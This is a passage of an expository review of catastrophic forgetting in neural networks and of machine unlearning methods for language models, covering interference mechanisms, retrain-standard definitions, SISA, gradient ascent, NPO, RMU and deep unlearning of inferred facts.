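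Nothing in the new data could have taught the model the facts about A, so the facts that returned must have survived in the weights. Palit and colleagues confirmed this with a test when the model's performance was lowest. Among only the answers in A's half, the model still ranked the correct one first for 86 per cent of the old facts. It failed because it now ranked answers from the other half higher. Zheng and colleagues had named this kind of loss of access "spurious forgetting" in 2025.

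### How a shared shift hides facts

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a much simpler network that links keys to values. A key stands for a question, such as where a certain person was born, and a value stands for its answer. Each key has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is the shared direction, e_i is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about birthplaces, for example, share most of their wording and differ in the name. The network converts a key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i, and rescales that state to a fixed length. It then uses a second set of weights, W₂, to compute a probability for every possible answer. Every standard transformer includes this kind of rescaling, called normalization.

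This small network goes through the same collapse, recovery and erosion when the keys share structure, the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, and the network normalizes its hidden states. If the keys share little structure, or the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, it forgets only gradually. Without normalization, its recall of the old facts collapses and never recovers.

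The collapse follows from the rule about overlap. While the network trains on n new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a changes at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

The sum runs over the new facts b. The term in brackets is the overlap between an old and a new key, and δ_b is the gradient of the new fact's loss with respect to its own hidden state, which corresponds to the error in the two-weight example. Because all the keys share μ, every overlap is close to α. The overlaps between the keys' individual parts are small, vary in sign and largely cancel. This leaves α times the average error δ̄, which is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together in the same direction.

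If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, that movement makes answers from that half more likely for every question. The correct answer to a question about A then becomes less likely than some answer that is common among the new facts. B's answers already lie in the favoured half, so the shift does them little harm. When the new answers come from both halves, as in C, the pushes toward each half roughly cancel.

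The shared movement is also fast. Each new fact's error affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the average error affects every state with a weight of α. In the simulation, with n = 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the second weight is 64 times the first. The network therefore learns which half the new answers belong to long before it learns which answer goes with which person.

Normalization first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. Since every hidden state must have the same final length, a longer shared part leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the two parts are equally long, for instance, rescaling shrinks the individual part to 71 per cent of what it would be on its own. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the length s of the shared shift:

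ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here, d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state and σ is the size of its individual part. The quantity γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of σγ_shared − sγ_own determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

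At the start, γ_shared is positive because moving toward the right half improves the answers, and γ_own is negative because the network gives confident wrong answers about people it has not yet been trained on. Both terms make s grow. Once the predictions have moved to the right half, γ_shared drops to nearly zero. When the network has learned the individual new facts well enough, γ_own becomes positive. The large shared part now interferes with the new facts too, and training shrinks it for old and new facts alike. In a network without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term that could reverse the shift. A fuller version of the equation, which does not assume that all new facts lie equally far along the shared direction, matched the simulated shift to within 1 per cent of its range.

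The recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that undoes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. Training also biases W₂ toward the new answers, and normalization does not reverse this bias. Freezing W₂ raised the recovered accuracy from 56 to 61 per cent.

Erosion instead comes from the small overlaps between individual keys. These overlaps cancel on average, but each still nudges a particular old fact toward the answers of particular new ones. The nudges accumulate, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the network answered an old question wrongly, it gave the most similar new key's answer twice as often as a random new key's.

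### Removing the shift from trained models

If the shared shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. In the associative memory, Palit and colleagues deleted the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall of A from 17 to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall only from 55 to 91 per cent, because erosion had begun. Blocking the shared part throughout training prevented the collapse entirely but did not reduce the slower erosion. After 5,000 steps, recall of the old facts was 45 per cent with blocking and 51 per cent without it.

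In the transformers, the researchers computed the average change in output scores across all old facts about the same attribute and subtracted it. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with the additional layers, accuracy at the lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse followed by a recovery, so in these models the average change does not cause the full collapse alone. It brings the correct answers for old facts close to being outscored by wrong ones, and changes specific to each fact cause many of them to be outscored.

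They then turned to OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters pretrained on real text. They tested its old knowledge on 422 facts about matters such as citizenship and company headquarters, 87 per cent of which it answered correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it either on facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, or on facts about real products and their manufacturers. They then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. That direction accounted for about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical change.

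| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit also makes the model lose some of the new facts, so it might merely be undoing the training. Palit and colleagues checked this for the products by comparing edited and unedited models that knew equally many new facts. When each knew 66 per cent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79 per cent of the old ones, while the unedited model, at that point in its training, recalled 72 per cent.

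The old facts recovered by themselves only after training on invented people. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared direction stops being useful once the model has found the right region of the vocabulary. A product's name does give a clue, since a car usually comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it. Palit and colleagues suggest that the regularities that help a model generalize to new facts may be what keeps the old ones hidden. However, the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and the explanation is based on a single pretrained model.

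### Fast and slow forgetting

A single accuracy score can thus combine a shared loss of access, which may reverse, with a gradual change to individual facts, which tends toward loss of storage. The two also respond differently to the length of training. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the lowest point in accuracy on the old facts moved from step 34 to step 100, but each time the model had learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts by then. For a given set of new facts, the end of the collapse depended on how much the model had learned, not on the number of steps. A researcher who stopped training at the lowest point would conclude that the old facts were gone, though most of them might have returned with more training.

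Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar separation with another method. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules when generating text, but could still interpret them in a text and use them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

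Halving the learning rate doubled the time before a rule disappeared from the output but quadrupled the time before its internal representation broke down. Luo and colleagues conclude that the slow loss comes from noise accumulated over many training steps. Palit and colleagues instead attribute erosion to the content of the new facts, and both processes could occur in the same model. The fast change also differs, because the deleted rules did not return to the output by themselves, since the new data did not require them.

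### Where in the weights interference falls

Old and new learning meet in a small part of each weight matrix, according to Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*. Any weight matrix W is a sum of modes:

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each mode responds to one input pattern of the layer, v_k, and produces one output pattern, u_k, with a strength σ_k called the singular value. In a matrix of random numbers, these strengths fall within a band predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem of random matrix theory. Training pushes some of them out of the band. Kallel and colleagues call the modes outside the band the spectral edge and those inside it the bulk.

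They trained three networks, each on four tasks in a row. One learned to imitate robot-arm movements, the image classifier ResNet-18 learned groups of objects, and the language model GPT-2 learned English, mathematics, computer code and German. After each task, they undid the weight changes that involved edge modes. This worsened performance on the task the network had just learned. On the first task, the loss in performance was at least ten times as large as when they undid changes to an equal number of bulk modes. Undoing the edge-mode changes also improved performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the changes that helped the network learn the new task had also caused some of the forgetting.

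New learning changes the edge because a layer's gradient is the product of its input and its error. Before ResNet-18 and the other two networks trained on the second task, that task's inputs to the three layers shown in detail already matched the stronger edge patterns 6.3 to 7.3 times as well as they matched bulk patterns. The earlier layers process every task's data and tend to produce the same patterns again, so two tasks can overlap inside a network even when their data look unrelated.

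After all four tasks, 97 per cent of the edge modes from the first task were still in the edge in the image and robot networks, and 81 per cent were in GPT-2. Later training seems to preserve these patterns but change how the layer connects them, and the earlier tasks depend on those connections.

Kallel and colleagues also blocked changes to the edge during training. This reduced the share of its gains on earlier tasks that ResNet-18 forgot from 54 per cent to 28 per cent, and performance on the new tasks fell very little. When they protected the same number of bulk modes instead, the network forgot 51 per cent. The benefit was smaller for language. GPT-2 forgot only about a tenth less when it learned the four kinds of text from scratch. When a pretrained GPT-2 learned four classification tasks, protecting the edge reduced the rise in loss on ordinary web text from 0.31 to 0.24, but did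 not help the model remember the earlier classification tasks. Changes outside the edge evidently cause a good deal of forgetting too.

The direction that Palit and colleagues removed is the strongest part of the change that fine-tuning makes, whereas the edge belongs to the weights before fine-tuning. Both results still suggest that a few directions cause a disproportionately large share of the interference.

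Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace the interference to a different part of the network, the output embeddings, which are the weights that turn its final state into a score for each token. They find the damage in the rows for tokens absent from the new training data. A one-line change to the training procedure removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Kallel and colleagues left the output embeddings out of their analysis. In the associative memory of Palit and colleagues, where the answers of A are also absent from the new data, the corresponding weights changed by only about 5 per cent during the collapse. Where interference occurs probably depends on how much of the old vocabulary the new data leave out, but nobody has compared these accounts on one model.

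### From synthetic facts to large models

Experiments with invented facts let researchers know exactly what a model has learned, but they may exaggerate how much large models forget. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of a real model and a common training method, including a model with 32 billion parameters. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before a round of training but incorrectly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, generally smaller in larger models, and highest for questions about culture and general knowledge. Earlier studies of models trained on one task after another had mostly reported much heavier losses.

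Training settings account for part of that gap. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), fine-tuning runs that improved a new skill by similar amounts caused widely different amounts of forgetting. Low learning rates and small batches caused little, while aggressive settings could cause catastrophic forgetting. Palit and colleagues likewise found that the collapse worsened as the learning rate increased. An experiment that uses a high learning rate on a small model will therefore show interference at its worst.

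A model can forget little on average and still lose something important. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, getting better at mathematics does not make up for losing some trained safety behaviour, such as refusals. Their count also includes only failed answers, so it cannot be used to distinguish facts the model still stores but fails to produce from facts that have been erased.

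The overlap rule has the best support outside artificial settings. Kaplan and colleagues found the same general pattern in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak. The evidence for spontaneous recovery is much weaker, coming from small networks and one model with a billion parameters. In that model, the old facts recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary. Most real training data contain regularities, as the data on products and manufacturers did, and with those data the old facts stayed hidden until the researchers edited the weights.

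## Machine unlearning and what it promises

Interference affects whatever shares weights with the new data, whereas machine unlearning starts with a request to remove something specific. A novelist might withdraw an interview, a publisher might want its books removed from a model, or a regulator might want a model to contain no useful information about nerve agents. A learning agent can easily delete a stored note, but removing information from a model's weights is difficult. Researchers also disagree about what counts as successful removal.

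### The retrain standard

The strictest test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. The remaining data, D \ F, are the retain set. Unlearning is exact when

Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D \ F) have the same probability distribution

The test compares distributions because training involves chance. A training program starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that different weights therefore do not prove different training data, and that models trained on different data can end up with the same weights. Evidence of exact unlearning has to come from the procedure that produced the model, because inspecting the finished model cannot establish it.

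A looser version tolerates a small gap. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Here ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ in proportion, and δ is a small fixed allowance on top. Suppose S contains every model that gives Marrowick a probability above one half as Dorrit Hale's birthplace, and retraining without her interview produces such a model in 2 per cent of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning must produce one in 1.7 to 2.3 per cent of runs. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning again. The formula comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, and some certified methods guarantee it by adding noise during training.

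Some data leave almost nothing to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* uses a memorization score to measure how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on it:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, if trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, if trained without x]

"Correct" here means matching the label in the data. If someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as "chair", the photograph scores high, because a model will reproduce that label only if it trained on that photograph. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, since a model can learn to recognise cats from other pictures. If the ordinary photograph also has little effect on the model's other answers, the right way to unlearn it is to leave the model unchanged.

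### Three aims that share the name

People who ask for unlearning may want to delete the influence of data, remove knowledge, or suppress behaviour. If Hale wants only her interview deleted, the right comparison is a model trained without the interview. If she wants the model not to know her birthplace, the comparison model must also be trained without the encyclopaedia entry and every other text that reveals it. If she only wants the model not to tell strangers where she was born, suppression is enough.

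In their position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for deleting the influence of training data and call the other aims suppression, editing, alignment or obfuscation, depending on the method. They object mainly to the evidence used to show that unlearning has worked. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted only failures to answer. WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber security, treats lower accuracy as success and specifies no training data to delete. If failure to answer is the only measure, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a model retrained without the data might still get some answers partly right.

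Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that unlearning has removed the data. For any unlearned model, they construct a second one with identical outputs. Its hidden layer also contains all the features the model had before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero.

One objection to the retrain standard is that few developers could afford to retrain a very large model just to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer can compare the model with a stated substitute, such as the last version saved before the data was added. A developer without a substitute can still claim that the model no longer discloses the content, which is often all users need.

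*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* also proposes separate terms, but it calls the retrain standard "untraining". It uses "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour from a model when the forget set may contain only some examples of it. The target for unlearning is a model trained without any examples of the concept or behaviour. Suppose 1,000 poisoned records teach a model to misbehave, and its developer finds only 100 of them. Untraining those 100 should produce a model like one trained with the other 900 still in the data, which would probably misbehave too. Unlearning has to generalise from the 100 records to all 1,000. The paper cites experiments in which algorithms designed for untraining failed badly at this task.

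Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, defend extending unlearning from training data to knowledge. Regulators and business customers usually have no access to the training data, so they can only describe the knowledge they want removed. In one example, a car maker retires a sedan and asks for an image-recognition model to stop recognising it. Engineers would have to collect new photographs of the sedan as a substitute for the forget set, and they would have no retrained model to compare with. Tan and Gong add that people also tend to forget details while keeping general concepts. That resemblance may inspire useful methods, but it doesn't provide a test of success, which Tan and Gong concede the field lacks. For instance, if someone asks a model to unlearn a public figure, it is unclear whether the model should also lose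 what that person did.

The practical case for the wider use of "unlearning" is good, because people will make such requests whatever they are called. But the two proposals from 2026 give the term incompatible meanings, so readers can learn little from the word alone about what a developer has achieved. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" if each came with its own guarantee and test, which seems the most workable compromise.

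### Retraining in whole or in part

Full retraining discards the old model and trains a new one on the retain set, so nothing from the forget set carries over and the result meets the standard by definition. But it takes a lot of computation, and a shortcut is hard to find because each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced. If a model was trained on Hale's interview early on, every later step changed slightly, and there is no efficient way to calculate and subtract that difference in a large neural network.

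Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to confine each record's influence before anyone asks to delete it. Suppose a developer randomly splits 100,000 records into ten shards of 10,000, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines the models' answers by vote. If the record to be deleted is in shard 4, only model 4 was trained on it. The developer deletes the record and retrains model 4 on the other 9,999, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining all ten models. The removal is exact because none of the resulting models was trained on the deleted record.

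Dividing a shard into slices can save more work. The developer splits shard 4 into ten slices of 1,000 records, trains on slice 1, saves the weights, continues on slices 1 and 2 together, saves again, and so on until the model has trained on all ten. If Hale's record is in slice 7, it had no effect on the weights saved after slice 6, so retraining can resume from there. With the same number of passes through the data at each stage, the ten stages take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of work, 55 in all. Repeating stages 7 to 10 takes 34 units, which is 62 per cent of the work for one shard, or about 6 per cent of full retraining. Deleting a record in slice 10 would take less than 2 per cent of full retraining, but slicing saves no work if the record is in slice 1.

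The savings shrink as requests accumulate. Ten requests arriving together would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and 30 would affect nearly all of them. Accuracy can also fall, because each model learns from only a tenth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Compared with full retraining, it was 4.63 times as fast for 8 requests on shopping data and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained network avoided most of that loss. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

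Exact deletion can take much less computation in simple models that depend on the data only through sums. Removing one person from an average, for example, only requires subtracting that person's number from the total and dividing by the smaller count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers with fixed features, and their method matched retraining in all 2,400 deletions they tested. With hand-designed features, a classifier was only 49 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Features from a pretrained network raised accuracy to 98 per cent, but the deletion guarantee does not cover the data used to train that network.

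### Lowering the probability of an answer

Most practical methods for language models edit the finished model. Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training rule:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L_F(θ_old)

Here L_F is the loss on the forget set. Each step raises the loss on Hale's interview, making the model less likely to produce its text. Gradient ascent is meant to undo the earlier training, but it starts from the final weights instead of retracing the original steps, and it leaves in place whatever later training built on the interview.

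Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this push but keeps its size, so the push grows as p falls. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it stays close to 1 however unlikely the token becomes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the match with a retrained model improved briefly and then got worse, while general performance quickly dropped to zero and the model began to produce gibberish.

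Gradient ascent also acts on every token in the unwanted text. In "Hale was born in Marrowick", it lowers the probability of "was" and "in" as well as "Marrowick". *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the general damage to this penalty on common words.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers without preferred ones. For a question x and an unwanted answer y, its loss is

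L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_θ is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating the loss shows that each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and this factor are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and to 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A drop that large is quite possible for a long passage, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

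Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, negative preference optimization (NPO) moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On the TOFU benchmark, NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the training data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

Gradient ascent and NPO both change the weights to make particular wordings less likely. The lost probability goes to other wordings, some of which may express the same fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* cites experiments in which models stopped producing the target text after either method, but still gave the unwanted information in related outputs. Neither loss includes a comparison with a retrained model.

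### Disturbing internal activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Zhang, Qian and colleagues describe it as a combination of two losses. One steers the activations for hazardous text toward a random direction, and the other keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. At a chosen layer with activations h, the combined loss is

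L_RMU = ‖h_θ(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h_θ(x_retain) − h_ref(x_retain)‖²

Here u is a random direction, c sets how far the activations should move along it, h_ref is the activation before unlearning, and α sets the importance of preserving activations on harmless text. Two passages about different nerve agents would normally produce different activations. After RMU, both should produce nearly the same meaningless pattern, so the later layers receive little usable information about either passage. RMU changes only weights at or before the chosen layer.

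A model retrained without the hazardous text would probably give a fluent but uninformed answer to a question about nerve agents. RMU is designed to disrupt the model's processing instead, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as obfuscation.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on three language models. To identify the keywords each model relied on, they removed each token from a question in turn and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. After unlearning, the models relied on largely the same keywords as before for 70 per cent of the questions about news articles that they still answered correctly, and for 35 per cent of those they no longer answered correctly. On hazardous-knowledge questions, the figures were much closer, at 24 and 18 per cent. Part of the apparent unlearning may therefore be loss of access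 to facts the models still store, which would help explain why unlearned facts can return.

### Dependence on the order of earlier training

Gradient ascent and NPO need only a trained model and a forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods local and shows that they cannot meet the retrain standard in general, because their outcome depends on the order of earlier training.

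The proof uses linear regression, in which a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Two models train on the same two datasets, A and B, in opposite orders. Each stage of training fits the weights to one dataset while keeping them near their previous values, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set.

A model with one weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the forget set gives 1 as the correct output, and the two models output 1.1 and 1.2 because they trained in different orders. Gradient ascent on the squared error pushes each output away from 1, in proportion to its current distance. If each step makes that distance half as large again, the outputs after ten steps are about 6.8 and 12.5. The gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 5.8. For many weights, the difference after t steps is

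Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where Δ_0 is the difference before unlearning, I is the identity matrix, and X contains the k inputs in the forget set. Any part of Δ_0 that affects the outputs on those inputs grows exponentially. After enough steps, at least one of the two models must be far from any single retrained model.

The standard would still fail for long unlearning runs if each training order had its own retrained model, because two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned ones keeps growing. Using separate retrained models is a more plausible fix for short runs, which developers prefer because long ones destroy the model.

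Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, on general instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and kept the other stages in the same order. They then applied unlearning to the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified NPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

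In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first in training, but by only 2.9 when it came last. Unlearning was slowest immediately after the refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training. The experiments did not include retrained models, so they don't show which outcomes came closest to the target.

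Yu and colleagues also found that the order in which a model learns answers can determine whether forgetting is superficial or deep. In superficial forgetting, one wording of an answer becomes less likely but another wording with the same meaning does not. In deep forgetting, both become less likely. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal, and varied the order in which the model learned these three responses. They then applied gradient ascent to one of the harmful wordings. Four of the six orders led to superficial forgetting and two to deep forgetting. Forty requests are too few to show how common each outcome is, but the unlearning method clearly did not determine the outcome by itself.

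Under the impossibility result, a developer with only the final weights and the forget set cannot promise retrain equivalence for every model. The result does not cover SISA, which organises training in advance, or methods that use the retain set, such as RMU or fine-tuning on that set.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model has unlearned every wording of "Hale was born in Marrowick", but still encodes the facts that she was born in her grandmother's house and that the house was in Marrowick. Anyone who extracts both facts can work out her birthplace. Logicians have studied a similar problem since the 1980s under the name belief contraction.

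The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in July 2026) describes the standard theory. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. Giving up a sentence p is called contraction and written K ÷ p. The success postulate requires that p not follow from the remaining beliefs, unless p is a logical truth. An agent that gives up its belief about Hale's birthplace must therefore also give up the belief about her grandmother's house or the belief about where it was, and logic does not determine which. In one version of the theory, beliefs are ranked by their value to the agent, which gives up the less valuable ones first.

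Contraction should also remove no more than necessary. The standard theory expresses this with the recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The plus sign means adding a sentence and everything that then follows logically. In words, an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again must regain all its original beliefs.

In Hansson's counterexample to the recovery postulate, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe that she had a child, without assuming a son or a daughter. Under the recovery postulate, however, the reader would again believe that she had both.

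This happens because the original beliefs imply "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional does not imply that she had a child, so a contraction that satisfies recovery keeps it. When the reader later learns that Cleopatra had a child, the conditional restores the belief that she had a son, and a similar one restores the belief that she had a daughter.

For unlearning, satisfying the recovery postulate would be a failure. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose all information about Hale's medical history. If the model satisfied the postulate, telling it only that Hale had been ill could make it name her illness.

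Recovery does not hold in general for a belief base, which, like an agent's notes, is a list of sentences that does not automatically include their consequences. If an agent deletes the notes "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", adding a note that she had a child restores neither. For sets that do include all their consequences, finding a plausible form of contraction without recovery is still an open problem. One proposal, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but has an odd result. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up means losing the other too.

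The theory applies to language models only by analogy, because their weights are neither a list of sentences nor a logically complete set. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tests the problem experimentally. In its example, a model must unlearn that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and under the paper's rules these two facts imply the one to be unlearned. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains.

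Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. After teaching these facts to four language models, they tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Deep unlearning of a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts, and there was usually more than one set of facts that could be removed. The researchers therefore searched for sets of deletions that were sufficient but included no unnecessary facts, and compared each result with the sets they found. Recall is the share of the best-matching set that the model lost, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept.

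They tested gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the unwanted fact. One subtracts the resulting change in the weights, and the other uses the copy to adjust next-token probabilities. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, but no method reached 80 per cent on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters came closest, keeping 77 per cent of the other facts when recall reached 80 per cent. That recall is still too low, because anything below 100 per cent leaves at least one way to deduce the target. The methods damaged knowledge of other family relationships more than knowledge of biographical facts such as jobs and birth years, as the overlap rule for interference would suggest.

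Deep unlearning can require more than the retrain standard. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Camila's child, a retrained model will still learn who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is. It meets the standard even if it can deduce the missing fact from those facts.

Real knowledge is also less tidy than 48 exact rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats facts as uncertain and extracts a network of related facts from the model. It then uses a second language model as an adversary to test whether the target can be inferred from them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backward from a target to find the supporting facts and selects which to sever. But someone still has to decide how far the removal should extend, because the training data cannot settle that. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France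 should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

### The contrast with ordinary forgetting

Unlearning differs from ordinary forgetting in who or what selects the target, what causes the change, and how people judge the result.

| | Designed decay | Interference | Machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the target | A general rule, usually about age and use | Overlap with new training data | A person's request |
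| What drives the change | Time or turns of conversation | Learning something else | A procedure directed at the target |
| What standard applies | Whether the agent's memory remains useful | None, since the loss is a side effect | The retrain standard for data, or a chosen test for knowledge or behaviour |

Under the retrain standard, a model can also forget too much. A model that forgot Hale's birthplace along with her interview would fail the test if the encyclopaedia entry was still in the retain set.

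## Lack of rehearsal, and when it does the work of unlearning

If Dorrit Hale withdraws her interview, the developer's simplest response is to remove it from the training data and keep training the model on everything else. Rehearsal here would mean further training on the interview, and without it nothing repairs the damage that new learning does to what the model learned from the interview. Traces of an old example usually fade in a model that keeps training, though not in a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The retrain standard requires more than fading, since the model must be indistinguishable from one that never saw the interview.

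### Measuring how fast an example fades

Asking the model where Hale was born would not show whether the interview still affects it, because the model may have learned the answer from an encyclopaedia. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) instead used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. Training on an example lowers the model's loss on it, so the attacker can guess that any example with a loss below some threshold was in the training data.

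A single threshold works poorly because a sentence of common phrases has a low loss in any model, and a list of rare names may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Stronger attacks set a threshold for each example by comparing models trained with and without it. Suppose the loss on Hale's interview is about 3.0 in models trained without it and 2.0 in models trained with it. A loss of 2.1 is then strong evidence that the model was trained on the interview.

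Jagielski and colleagues count an example as forgotten if, k steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds at no more than a chosen rate. When the attacker must choose between two equally likely possibilities, a success rate of 50 per cent is no better than chance.

To measure this, they trained pairs of models on the same data, except that one model in each pair was also trained on a few unusual examples. They then continued training both models without those examples and ran the attack at intervals. For an image classifier trained on the examples ten times, it took about 20,000 steps for the share of the attacker's "was in the data" guesses that were correct to fall below 70 per cent. For examples used once, the share was already below 70 per cent after 200 steps.

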